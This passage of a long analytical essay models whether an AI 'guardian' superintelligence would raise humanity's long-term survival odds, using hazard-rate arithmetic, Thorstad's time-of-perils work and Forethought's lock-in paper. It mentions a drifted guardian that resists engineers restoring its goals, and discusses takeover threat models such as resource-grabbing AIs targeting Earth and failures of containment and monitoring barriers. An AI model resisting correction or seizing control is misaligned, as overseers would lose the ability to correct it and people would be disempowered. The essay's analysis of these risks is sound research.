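*Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, a 2025 LessWrong post, is more pessimistic even about a world of many AIs. The author assumes for the sake of argument that the first superintelligences are somewhat kind, defences against runaway AIs work, and the Earth has special protection. But in this scenario nobody fully solves alignment and no authority is in charge. The author still expects most biological humans to be gone within 10 to 80 years, through death, forced uploading into computers or something similar, and thinks even 80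 years is unrealistically long.

Competition among unaligned AIs could threaten the Earth even if most of them were kind to people. AIs can copy and modify themselves, and a few will care more than the rest about grabbing resources. Suppose these few start with 1% of all resources and devote none of them to people, so the ratio of their holdings to those of the kinder AIs grows by 10% a year. They would overtake the kinder AIs in about 48 years, or in less than five if everything happened ten times faster. Once the solar system ran out of unclaimed resources, the Earth would be an obvious target.

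The author learned how tempting this is from playing Factorio, a video game about building factories on an alien planet. The only visible oil was in the middle of an alien colony. The author went to great trouble to find another oil field, but noticed that destroying the colony would have been much easier.

The author thinks kind superintelligences could probably see this coming and agree to stop it, if they acted while they were still dominant. One commenter objects that nobody in 1712 could have planned a safe path from the steam engine to the internet, and that concentrating power to control the future may be more dangerous than proceeding without a plan. The author admits to being very uncertain.

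Barak and this author disagree about whether the aligned side can keep its lead. Barak assumes that it will, and he wants a fixed and sufficiently large share of computing power to go to safety. The author thinks competition will wear that lead away unless somebody sets up a permanent safeguard. Such a safeguard would be very nearly an aligned guardian, because it would have to be extremely powerful and also wise enough to let unfamiliar but valuable things happen.

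### Where the path to disaster could be blocked

In an October 2026 paper, Sienicki and Sienicki examine what would have to go wrong for AI to eliminate humanity, but they give no probability. They describe six barriers that might fail in the case of a misaligned AI acting on its own. The table lists these barriers alongside measures from the same paper that could strengthen them or limit the damage.

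| Barrier | How it fails | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | The AI departs from its designers' aims | Narrow permissions and close supervision |
| Evaluation | Tests miss a dangerous ability, or managers ignore the results | Repeated tests with the tools the AI will really use |
| Containment | The AI can affect the world through tools or people | Access only to what the task needs |
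| Governance | Competition or weak enforcement lets a dangerous system through | Several independent approvals, international standards |
| Intervention | Nobody notices in time or can stop it | Monitoring tied to people with authority to act, automatic limits |
| Recovery | Survivors can't rebuild or regain control | Independent backups, ways to manage without AI |

The order isn't fixed, and some routes bypass a barrier. A terrorist could use a perfectly obedient AI. People could also hand over decisions one by one, without any sudden catastrophe, until they could no longer take them back.

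Sienicki and Sienicki warn against assuming that the barriers fail independently. If each has a 50% chance of failing and the failures are independent, all six fail about 1.6% of the time. But if evaluation, governance and intervention rely on the same faulty monitoring software, they may fail together, which would raise the figure to about 6%.

A guardian makes this worse because its job requires people to remove some of the barriers. It needs wide access to the world, which weakens containment. It must act within minutes and resist attackers, which makes intervention harder. If it is unaligned, it may also prevent recovery. If only alignment, evaluation and governance are left, and each still has an independent 50% chance of failing, there is a 12.5% chance that all three fail, so most of the protection has to come before people switch the guardian on.

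### Could it ever be better than none?

On MIRI's figures, an unaligned superintelligence would almost never be better than having none. If it has a 90% chance of causing extinction, a world without superintelligence would need a risk of about 2.3% a year to do as badly over a century. Ord's estimates for risks other than AI add up to about 7% for the whole century, or roughly 0.07% a year.

Greenblatt's 25% makes the comparison closer. The hazard rate without superintelligence would have to be about 0.29% a year, four times Ord's figure, for the chances of survival over a century to be equal. If Ord's 7% recurred every century and every catastrophe meant extinction, humanity's chance of survival would fall to 75% after about four centuries. After that, humanity would be more likely to survive with an unaligned superintelligence, assuming that if it spared humanity at the start, it would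 then protect humanity from everything else.

But this counts only whether the species survives. Greenblatt estimates that about four billion people would die in expectation, and he expects the survivors to have no power. Losing power permanently might itself be an existential catastrophe. Some people would accept this if the AIs built a worthwhile civilisation of their own. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities* that they sympathise with such hopes, but they think that rushing to build superintelligence would ruin those hopes too.

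The case for a mostly kind superintelligence is more plausible. Suppose it takes distant galaxies that people would have liked for themselves, but prevents wars and plagues and leaves people to govern the Earth. In a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass and a battery, that would probably be better than having no superintelligence. It might also be better than having many AIs with none in charge. The "nice-ish" post warns about competition, which requires rivals, and a single superintelligence could suppress them.

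I think this case is possible, but nobody could sensibly aim for it. The builders would need to know beforehand that they had got the important values right and only the unimportant ones wrong, and that the AI wouldn't later change its mind about the Earth.

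## How much can a guardian that may fail improve the expected future?

Seat belts fail in some crashes and very occasionally trap someone in a burning car, but they are worth wearing because they prevent many more deaths than they cause. A guardian that starts out aligned could also fail in two ways. It could be unable to prevent a disaster, or its values could drift until it caused one itself. Whether it is worth having depends on how often each failure happens compared with how often it prevents a disaster.

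### A survival model

Let h be the hazard rate without a guardian. Assuming the guardian is aligned on its first day, the hazard rate with one is u + d, where u covers the events it can't prevent and d covers catastrophic drift, meaning value drift bad enough to cause an existential catastrophe.

At a constant hazard rate, as in the fossil-record estimate, the chance of surviving T years is e^(−hT) without a guardian and e^(−(u + d)T) with one, so the guardian helps whenever u + d is below h. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on the pace of AI development, gives the general rule, which also covers changing rates. If the hazard adds up to H over a period, the probability of catastrophe in that period is 1 − e^(−H).

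That condition is easier to meet than it looks, because h already includes u. A cosmic disaster too big for the guardian to stop would also kill everyone in a world without a guardian. The difference h − u is the hazard from catastrophes the guardian could prevent, so the guardian helps as long as it fails catastrophically less often than those catastrophes would otherwise happen. The condition is harder to meet if the guardian creates new dangers, for instance by frightening a nuclear power into attacking.

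The numbers below are only illustrative. The value of h is 0.1% a year, a little over half the 0.18% implied by Ord's total of 1 in 6 per century, which includes the risk from AI.

| World | Hazard rate per year | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years | Survives 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guardian | h = 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| Guardian with rare drift | u = 0.01%, d = 0.01% | 98% | 82% | 14% |
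| Guardian with frequent drift | u = 0.01%, d = 0.2% | 81% | 12% | Practically 0 |

The second guardian is as good as the first at stopping plagues and wars, but humanity would be better off without it. On these figures, the break-even drift hazard is 0.09% a year, or about one catastrophic failure every 1,100 years.

### Improvement without a guarantee

Even with the better guardian, humanity's chance of surviving falls toward zero over time. It is 82% over 1,000 years, 14% over 10,000 years and about one in 500 million over 100,000 years. Any constant hazard, however small, has the same effect eventually. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* gives the example of a 0.001% chance of extinction every thousand years. A billion years contains a million such periods, and the chance of surviving all of them is about 0.0045%.

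A guardian that only delays a catastrophe still does some good, just as a doctor does by curing pneumonia in a patient who will eventually die of something else. With a constant hazard, the average wait for a catastrophe is one divided by the hazard rate. The better guardian lengthens that wait from 1,000 years to 5,000. We would have to show that a guardian's hazard falls towards zero to claim that it would keep humanity safe forever, but not to claim that it would improve our prospects.

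### If drift becomes more likely with age

The drift hazard may not stay constant. A guardian might be very reliable in its first decade and less so after it had rewritten its own software many times, in a world its builders never imagined. Suppose the drift hazard starts at zero and grows in a straight line, so that it is a × t in year t. By year T the total drift hazard is aT²/2, the area of a triangle T years wide and aT high. The two worlds have the same chance of survival when

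hT = uT + aT²/2, which gives T = 2(h − u)/a.

If the drift hazard rises by 0.001 percentage points a year (a = 0.00001), with h and u as before, it reaches 0.09% a year after 90 years. This equals the hazard the guardian removes, so from then on the guardian adds more risk than it removes. Humanity's chance of surviving those 90 years is 95% with the guardian and 91% without. The gap closes over the next 90 years, and the survival curves cross at 180 years. After 500 years, the chance of survival is 27% with the guardian and 61% without.

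Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a probability of extinction is informative only with a clear time horizon. This guardian, for example, is worth having if you look 100 years ahead but not if you look 500 years ahead. The average wait for a catastrophe is about 390 years with the guardian and 1,000 years without it.

Nobody knows whether drift would grow in a straight line. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes an extinction hazard that does, but for a different reason. That hazard is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so it rises by a fixed amount each year while the economy grows exponentially. The paper also considers a hazard that rises towards a limit. If a guardian's drift hazard levelled off below 0.09% a year, the curves would never cross.

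Maintenance could also change the result. If engineers could restore the guardian's original goals every 20 years, resetting the drift hazard to zero each time, the hazard would average 0.01% a year, the same as for the better guardian in the table. Humanity's chance of surviving 1,000 years would again be about 82%. But each repair would carry its own transition risk. With a 1% chance of disaster per repair, the 82% would fall to about 50%, which is still higher than 37%. A guardian that had already drifted would also have a reason to resist the engineers.

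### When nobody knows the hazard

Nobody has measured u or d. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, nobody has even measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the hazard. Putting an average of the plausible rates into the formula can give the wrong answer.

Suppose the guardian is equally likely to be either of the two in the table. The average hazard rate is then 0.115% a year, which is worse than with no guardian, but the average chance of going 1,000 years without a catastrophe is 47%, which is better. This is because catastrophe probably comes early under the bad guardian, after which its higher hazard rate does no further harm, while the good guardian's benefit keeps growing for centuries. Over the first 100 years, the uncertain guardian is slightly worse than none (an 89.5% chance of avoiding catastrophe, against 90.5%).

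Uncertainty about h works in the same way. *Extinction risk and longtermism* discusses the economist Nicholas Stern's figure of 0.1% a year, which another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thinks is at least ten times too high. If Stern's figure and one ten times lower are equally credible, humanity's average chance of lasting 10,000 years is about 18%, the same as under a steady hazard of 0.017% a year. That rate is much closer to the lower figure than to Stern's.

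If Ng is right and h is only 0.01% a year, even the better guardian in the table would do harm, because its total hazard is 0.02%. In a world that safe, a guardian can prevent little, but the risk that it drifts is just as high.

### How large could the benefit be?

Many people hope that a guardian would secure a future of millions or billions of years, far more than a few thousand extra years. The philosopher David Thorstad has shown how much it would take to fulfil that hope.

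Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, starts from a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century of human existence has the same value v, every century brings the same risk r of extinction, and nothing has value after extinction. The next century counts only if humanity survives it, so its expected value is (1 − r)v. The one after that is worth (1 − r)²v, and so on. The whole series adds up to

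v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, the expected future is worth four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

With the rates in the table above, the future is worth about 9.5 centuries without a guardian, 49.5 with the better guardian and 4.3 with the worse one. The better guardian makes the future about five times as valuable. For the future to be worth a million centuries, the risk per century would have to be about one in a million, so u + d would have to be about one in 100 million a year. Even with no drift, the future would be worth only about 100 centuries if u were 0.01% a year.

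How much a guardian adds also depends on how long its protection lasts. In this model, a guardian that removed every risk for ten centuries and then vanished would add ten centuries' worth of value. Thorstad shows that halving the risk in the present century alone adds half a century's worth of value, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. A higher risk means there is more to prevent, but also that humanity will probably not last as long afterwards, and the two effects cancel out.

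A guardian could do better by lowering the risk in every century. Removing a fraction f of the risk each century adds f/(1 − f) × v/r. If the risk starts at 20%, a 10% cut in every century adds only five-ninths of a century's value, while a 90% cut adds 45 centuries' worth. Removing all risk forever would have infinite value, but Thorstad writes in *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the paper, that he knows of no proposal that could do it. Advocates who expect a guardian to eliminate every danger have in effect proposed this, but they haven't shown that it would work.

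The benefit grows if later centuries are better or more populous than this one. Suppose a guardian cuts the risk from 20% to 2% per century. If every century has the same value, the expected value of the future becomes about 12 times as large. If a century's value grows in proportion to its distance from now, the increase is about 120 times, and if it grows with the square of that distance, about 1,350 times. Thorstad also considers faster growth, which might happen if people settled space in every direction at once. He advises caution about assuming such growth, partly because demographic models project a shrinking population.

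*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) applies the same mathematics in economics. It treats the risk of death or extinction like a discount rate, so future benefits count for less because nobody may be around to enjoy them. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, a benefit due in 1,000 years counts for 37% of its full value. A guardian's residual hazard similarly discounts the value of everything people hope to do under its protection.

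### Could the risk keep falling?

The obvious reply to Thorstad is that r won't stay constant. If the hazard falls fast enough, humanity can have a good chance of surviving indefinitely. A hazard that starts at 0.1% a year and halves every century adds up to about 0.14 over all time, which leaves an 87% chance of never having a catastrophe. A slower fall may not be enough. If the hazard instead falls to half its starting value after 100 years, a third after 200, a quarter after 300 and so on, catastrophe is eventually certain, although humanity would have about a 40% chance of lasting a million years.

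According to the time of perils hypothesis, existential risk is high now and will later fall permanently to a very low level. Thorstad traces the idea to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined civilisations on many planets discovering enormous powers, with some learning to limit them in time and others perishing. In Thorstad's version, the risk is 20% per century for some number of centuries and then drops. The table gives the value, in centuries, of cutting the present century's risk by a tenth.

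| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The benefit is large only if the time of perils is short and the risk afterward is very low. *High risk, low reward* compares this to the situation of a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend and a long life follows, the person should do almost anything to survive it. If it lasts for a year, nothing is likely to help, and the person might as well enjoy the time left. The better guardian in the earlier example leaves a risk of about 2% per century, which isn't low enough even for the top row. It would improve our prospects a good deal but wouldn't end the time of perils.

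Carl Shulman, a researcher quoted in the EA Forum's *time of perils* entry, thinks that if civilisation survives, existential risk will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries. He expects technology to protect people from natural disasters, and cheap detectors and barriers to stop biological attacks. Settling space would keep a local disaster from destroying everyone. Aligned AI would block threats from misaligned AI, and AI police could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. Even a 50% chance of reaching such a state would give humanity a very long expected future, about half as long as if reaching it were certain.

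Thorstad answers that people think the risk is high now because technology has become so destructive. Future technology will probably be even more powerful, so by the same reasoning, he argues, the risk should rise. In *High risk, low reward*, he considers three reasons it might fall instead.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds this too vague to support such a huge drop in risk. One example he considers is greater unity between countries. Some countries already have at least 5% of the world's population, so if one of them began to care about everyone, it would care about at most twenty times as many people. He reckons this could make reducing existential risk at most twenty times as important to that country, which is far less than the hypothesis requires.

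Leopold Aschenbrenner argues on economic grounds that people should spend a growing share of their wealth on safety as they get richer, because extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose. In his model, the risk may rise for several centuries before falling towards zero. Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most of the feared risk comes from new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a machine that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also push one towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, although each country would prefer to let the others pay.

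Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but those are a tiny part of the total risk. Thorstad doubts that a superintelligence able to control all life on Earth would be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists".

In a footnote, he mentions the argument that matters most here, that AI might end the time of perils by putting civilisation under a single entity that could manage existential risks. He deliberately sets it aside, saying the question is too difficult to settle in one paper. His objections therefore leave open whether a guardian could do what wisdom, wealth and space travel probably can't. But this would be hard under his model, because the risk of the guardian itself drifting would also have to become tiny and remain so.

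### Eighteen premises

*Charting the precipice* (Bernard, 2023), a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, lists 18 premises that would have to be true for aligned AI to end the time of perils and make reducing existential risk overwhelmingly valuable. The right-hand column below shows what someone would need to believe to claim only that an aligned guardian would improve the expected future.

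| Premises for the strong claim | Needed for mere improvement |
|---|---|
| 1–2. Advanced AI that can plan is feasible and affordable, and there are strong incentives to deploy it | The guardian exists |
| 3–5. Aligned AI is much harder to build than misaligned AI; some misaligned AI will seek power and permanently disempower humanity | Nothing, though this danger would raise h |
| 6. Other risks are significant but won't destroy humanity first | Some preventable risk, from any source |
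| 7. Aligned AI can solve the other existential risks | It can reduce some of them |
| 8. It also eliminates the risk of misaligned AI | It doesn't make that risk much worse |
| 9. It stays aligned indefinitely | Catastrophic drift is rare enough |
| 10. Bad actors never control intent-aligned AI | They rarely capture the guardian |
| 11. There are no unknown dangers | The guardian doesn't create too many new ones |
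| 12–16. Aligned AI creates great value; human lives are good; animals' lives aren't too bad; digital minds matter and their lives aren't too bad; we don't meet aliens | Humanity's survival is good overall |
| 17–18. Value adds up across lives, and future lives count nearly as much as present ones | Nothing |

If all 18 premises were necessary and independent, and each had a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all are true would be 0.00038%. At 75% each, it would be 0.56%. Bernard offers these figures only as an illustration and warns that they are subject to the multiple stage fallacy. This is the mistake of splitting a claim into many steps and giving each a moderate probability without considering how the steps support one another, which can make almost any claim look unlikely.

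Some of his premises depend on each other. An AI clever enough to prevent wars and plagues would probably also be able to stop a misaligned rival. If premise 7 has a 50% chance of being true, and premise 8 has a 90% chance when premise 7 is true, both hold 45% of the time, whereas multiplying 50% by 50% gives 25%. The number of premises is also partly a matter of taste. In a reply to a reader, Bernard said that the argument needs only its four main claims: high risk now, much lower risk later, a long and valuable future, and a morality that gives that future a lot of weight. Giving each of those a 50% chance produces a result of about 6%, over 16,000 times higher than with 18 premises.

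Bernard felt least sure of the claims that AI could drastically reduce the other risks and that it would stay aligned almost indefinitely. He thought "no unknown unknowns" was probably the least plausible premise. The weaker claim doesn't depend on that premise, because an unknown danger the guardian can't stop would also threaten people without a guardian. It also doesn't require alignment to last forever.

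The drift hazard must still be below h − u, and nobody can yet show that it would be. On the figures used earlier, a guardian would have to average more than 1,100 years between catastrophic failures, and no one has run any AI system for even a century.

### Expected outcomes and risk aversion

People who accept the same figures may still judge the gamble differently. Some value it at its average outcome, while risk-averse people give extra weight to avoiding bad outcomes and will accept a lower average in return for less uncertainty.

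If the only question is whether humanity lasts 1,000 years, risk aversion makes no difference, because anyone who wants humanity to survive should prefer an 82% chance to a 37% chance. It starts to matter when there are more than two possible outcomes. Suppose humanity would certainly have ten more good centuries without a guardian, but with one would have an equal chance of getting 49 or only one. The average with a guardian is 25, so someone who goes by the expected outcome chooses the guardian. But for a risk-averse person who thinks going from one century to two is as big an improvement as going from 20 to 40, the gamble is worth only as much as seven guaranteed centuries (the square root of 1 × 49), so ten without a guardian is better.

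Economists measure this kind of caution with a number, θ. When θ is zero, each additional unit of a good adds the same value; when it is one, each doubling does, as in the example. Above one, each doubling adds less than the last, and even unlimited wealth adds only a limited amount to wellbeing. *The Economics of p(doom)* applies θ to a world run by AI, where consumption grows faster but extinction is more likely. People with θ at or below one would tolerate much more existential risk than people with a higher θ, and faster growth would increase their tolerance by more.

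Risk aversion can also favour a guardian, because life without one is a gamble too. Suppose that humanity has an equal chance of getting 2 or 40 centuries without a guardian, and that a strict guardian would guarantee 15 but allow no more. Having no guardian gives the higher average, 21 centuries rather than 15. The same risk-averse person would value the gamble at about nine centuries and choose the guardian, just as homeowners buy fire insurance even though they expect to pay more than they get back.

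The two kinds of judge differ most over tiny chances of an enormous future. With Bernard's 0.56% and a future of a million centuries, the expected value is 5,600 centuries, far more than the 49.5 with the better guardian in the earlier example. Someone who goes strictly by expected outcomes would let that small chance decide the matter. Bernard notes that other decision theories give small probabilities less weight, and someone using one of those would care much more about whether the guardian was likely to help over the next few centuries.

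The case for a guardian depends on how bad drift would be as well as how likely it is. Sienicki and Sienicki define the expected loss from an event as its probability multiplied by the average loss if it happens, and they stress that quantifying the loss requires a choice of values. The survival model treats every catastrophe as equally bad. On the figures used earlier, someone who regards permanent rule by a drifted guardian as three times as bad as extinction should accept a guardian only if its drift hazard is below 0.03% a year, instead of 0.09%.

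## Which events could defeat an aligned guardian?

In the survival model, u covers every catastrophe that a guardian can't prevent. These catastrophes have very different causes, and some could happen only in a world with a guardian. The table sorts them into five kinds, assuming that the guardian's goals are still good.

| How the guardian fails | Example | Would people face the danger without a guardian? |
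|---|---|---|
| Nobody conceived of the event | A weapon based on undiscovered physics | Usually |
| It foresees the event but can't stop it | A nearby gamma-ray burst, vacuum decay, a stronger alien civilisation | Yes |
| It could stop the event only by means its values forbid | A plague it could contain only by destroying a city | Yes |
| Its well-meant acts, or technology it makes possible, do the harm | A vaccine with a fatal effect ten years later | No, or not so soon |
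| The guardian itself breaks down | A fault that stops every copy at once | No |

### Dangers that exist with or without a guardian

An event that nobody has yet conceived of might defeat an aligned guardian. In 1900, even a careful list of threats to humanity would have left out nuclear war, because physicists hadn't yet discovered the atomic nucleus. A superintelligence would presumably think of many dangers that people have missed, but perhaps not all of them. Bernard notes that if technology can advance without limit, new threats may always lie ahead. Even if it can't, some future inventions may be deadly.

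A gamma-ray burst is a brief, extremely powerful jet of radiation from a dying star or a collision between two stars. It travels at the speed of light, so nobody could detect it before it arrived. A guardian might still identify the stars most likely to produce one and prepare underground shelters.

Shelters would not protect anyone from vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If one spot dropped to a lower state, the change would spread at nearly the speed of light, altering the laws of physics and destroying everything in its path. *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (Stone, Saleh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 20 physicists on how likely it is that such a drop is possible. Their answers averaged 45.6%, but seven gave 70% or more, seven gave 10% or less, and six said 50%, often to mean that nobody can know. If such a drop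 is possible, calculations suggest that it is still extremely unlikely to happen by itself, even over billions of years.

The limit of about one sterilising cosmic disaster per billion years is inferred from when the Earth formed. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Max Tegmark and Bostrom point out that this was 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If disasters often ruined whole regions of space, most civilisations would have arisen on older planets, so the Earth's late formation suggests that such disasters are rare. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* objects that this reasoning contains a fundamental error. It works only for disasters that can ruin a region before its planets form, whereas hostile robots, for example, would probably attack planets that already existed. The objection doesn't seem to affect vacuum decay, which would ruin a region with or without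 planets. It also matters little for gamma-ray bursts, because astronomers have measured their frequency directly.

A guardian's own values could also stop it from preventing a disaster. Suppose a lethal virus gets loose in a city of two million people, and the only certain way to contain it is to kill everyone there. An aligned guardian would probably impose a quarantine instead and accept some risk that the virus escapes. Without a guardian, people would face the same virus, probably with a worse quarantine. However, terrorists who knew what the guardian would refuse to do could exploit those limits, for instance by building their laboratory under a children's hospital.

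Bernard adds that developers may have to give up some of an AI's abilities to reduce the risk of misalignment. A guardian made safer this way would be weaker against other threats.

### How far ahead could a guardian see?

A system is chaotic if small errors in measuring it grow exponentially. Suppose the error starts at δ and doubles every D days, so that after t days it is δ × 2^(t/D). If a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches ε, the forecast horizon is

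t = D × log₂(ε/δ).

*How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (2025) gives an equivalent formula. Because of the logarithm, even large improvements in measurement extend forecasts only modestly. If errors double every two days, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by about 20 days, because a thousand is roughly ten doublings. The next 20 days require another thousandfold improvement. Two days is realistic for the weather, since *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) estimates that errors in AI weather models double every 1.5 to 2.3 days.

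Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that no amount of intelligence can remove this kind of limit. All measurements have finite precision, and quantum physics guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms. Chaos can make that uncertainty matter surprisingly soon. Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the table's disks, so an error the size of an atom grows to the size of a disk after 12 bounces.

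For turbulent fluids such as the atmosphere, the logarithm rule may overstate how far ahead one can predict. *Designing turbulence through hierarchies* (2026) explains a mechanism that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed, in which errors pass from small eddies to larger ones and grow faster in the small ones. If an error takes eight days to spread from the second-largest eddies to the largest, four days for the step before that, two for the one before, and so on, the total never exceeds 16 days, however small the eddy in which the error starts. *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence* (2024) found, in a simplified computer model, that the random jiggling of molecules was enough to make the largest motions unpredictable, and that weaker noise didn't keep them predictable for longer.

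*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) may seem to contradict this. Vonich and Hakim made forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020 with GraphCast, an AI weather model, and adjusted each starting state until the forecast fitted what had happened. This cut the ten-day error by 86% on average, and the forecasts kept some skill beyond 30 days, about twice the usual limit.

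But they needed to know the outcome to find the right adjustments. And when they gave the adjusted states to a second model, the improvement peaked at only 21%, so many of the adjustments were probably making up for GraphCast's own faults. In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) accepted an adjustment to the starting state only if it helped both models. The two models then agreed much better about which starting states were good, but the method still required knowing the outcome. A guardian might forecast the weather somewhat further ahead than we can, but these experiments don't show that it could forecast months further ahead.

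A guardian could predict the paths of most asteroids for decades, because they aren't chaotic on that timescale. Even in a chaotic system, it could often predict averages, so it could build a sea wall of the right height without knowing the date of the next flood. People are harder to predict. Heninger and Johnson think it likely that chaos in the brain makes some important aspects of human behaviour inherently unpredictable. If so, no guardian could predict which student in a biology class would build a weapon ten years later.

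An aligned guardian might not need to foresee every threat. In the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, one commenter replies that an aligned AI would produce plans that don't rely on predicting the unpredictable. For example, a guardian that controls the supply of synthetic DNA doesn't have to know which student might misuse it. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* likewise accepts that chaos limits a superintelligence, but argues that it could still outsmart humanity. These are good replies to the claim that chaos makes a guardian useless, but they don't show that it could foresee everything.

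### Does undecidability rule out a reliable guardian?

A different kind of limit comes from computer science. A problem is undecidable if no program can give the correct yes-or-no answer in every case. Alan Turing's example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) uses the halting problem to prove that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether running it would harm people.

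For any program T that can't affect the outside world, we can write a second program that runs T and then harms somebody if T stops. The second program is harmful exactly when T stops, so a perfect harm detector would also solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. Rice's theorem extends the result to any property of what programs do that some programs have and others don't, including being aligned.

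The impossibility result is about checking every possible program. Some programs are obviously harmless, such as one that prints "hello" and then stops. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that billions of programs run safely enough without formal guarantees, although they doubt that we can assume the same of a superintelligence. A checker can also answer "don't know", and a guardian could refuse to run any program it couldn't prove safe, though this would ban some harmless ones.

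Engineers can also design an AI to be easier to check. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AIs from parts already proved safe and ensuring that they always stop after a limited number of steps. In principle, one could then check what the AI does with every possible input, but in practice there are far too many. Even an input of only 300 bits, about 40 characters of text, has more possible versions than there are atoms in the observable universe. Checking also requires a definition of "aligned" precise enough for a computer to apply.

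Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that such a check would cover only one fixed system. He argues that no general method can tell whether a system will still be safe after it next rewrites itself. Giving the job to a second AI doesn't help, since somebody would have to check that one too. But this is again a result about every possible rewrite, so a guardian could restrict itself to changes it can prove safe, although Gumbau Mezquita would count that as giving up some of its generality.

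So a guardian can't have a perfect test for dangerous rival AIs, and people can't have one for guardians either. The theorems don't establish how often an imperfect test would fail, and they are irrelevant to whether a guardian could deflect an asteroid.

### Surviving what nobody foresaw

A guardian could save people from some disasters without predicting them. Suppose it sets up three refuges, each with its own food, tools and medical supplies, and each with a 10% chance of failing in a global disaster. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

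Now suppose there is also a 1% chance of some shared problem that ruins all three, such as contaminated food from the same supplier. The chance of losing them all rises to about 1.1%, eleven times as high as before. Adding a fourth refuge would lower that chance only to about 1.01%, but cutting the chance of the shared problem to 0.1% would lower it to about 0.2%. The guardian would do better to give the refuges different suppliers, designs and crews than to build more of the same. At least one refuge should be able to manage without the guardian, because otherwise a failure of the guardian could ruin all of them.

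Redundancy is also central to Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They argue that an institution run by such AIs, once it dominated the world militarily and economically, could probably last for millions of years and perhaps trillions. Such an institution could be a guardian, but it could also serve almost any other goal.

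They don't think natural disasters would be much of a threat to the institution. It could keep copies of everything important around the world, so a local disaster couldn't destroy it. The worst asteroid impacts and eruptions do global damage mainly by filling the sky with dust, and AIs could get through several dark years on nuclear power or stored energy. Computers don't catch biological diseases, and error correction would make it very hard for computer viruses to evolve by accident. The Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, but probably not for a billion years or more, which leaves plenty of time to settle other solar systems.

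This argument is persuasive for the machines. But Forethought dismisses pandemics partly because an AI civilisation wouldn't need humans, and a guardian that outlives everyone it was protecting has failed. To protect people as well, it would have to store years of food in addition to years of electricity, because it couldn't restore a population from a backup as it could an AI.

Bernard's strong version of the argument seems to require that there be "no unknown unknowns", meaning that people or their AIs know about every existential risk and have a plan for each. Redundancy makes this requirement less demanding. If there are well-stocked communities on five continents, some will survive any disaster confined to one continent, even if nobody foresaw it. But the premise is still needed for unknown dangers that strike everywhere at once, including a hidden flaw that all the copies share. Forethought's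 survey of known disasters can't rule these out. Anyone who claims that a guardian will protect us for a million years has to believe that such dangers are extremely rare.

### Human enemies and aliens

Forethought is also confident that the institution could withstand hostile people and AIs. Loyal AIs could do all the essential work, so nobody could bring the institution down by going on strike. They could also outnumber everyone else and watch for plots. In the most extreme version, each person would have their own AI observer. Forethought quotes a 2022 price of about $10 an hour for enough computing power to match a human brain. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost some $700 trillion a year, several times the world's economic output. Forethought expects computing to become much cheaper and doubts that anything so extreme would be necessary. The institution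 might only have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, building a rival of similar strength or escaping into unclaimed space.

A rival AI would be harder to watch than a person. An observer may not understand what a more capable AI is doing, so the institution might have to ban any AI more capable than its own. A guardian that imposed such a ban would also have to decide whether to keep improving itself, and each improvement would bring some risk.

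The paper makes an exception for aliens, who might already be stronger when we met them. The outcome would then depend on whether attack is easier than defence across interstellar distances. The paper cites models in which we probably won't see another civilisation for billions of years, even on assumptions favourable to alien life. If those models are right, aliens hardly affect whether a guardian is worth having this millennium.

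### Dangers the guardian adds

Among destructive attacks, the authors are most uncertain about cyberattacks. They suspect that some hacks could cause worldwide damage if power were centralised, but not if it were spread out. Engineers call a part whose failure brings down the whole system a single point of failure. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed millions of the computers it was meant to protect. The damage was so widespread because so many organisations relied on the software.

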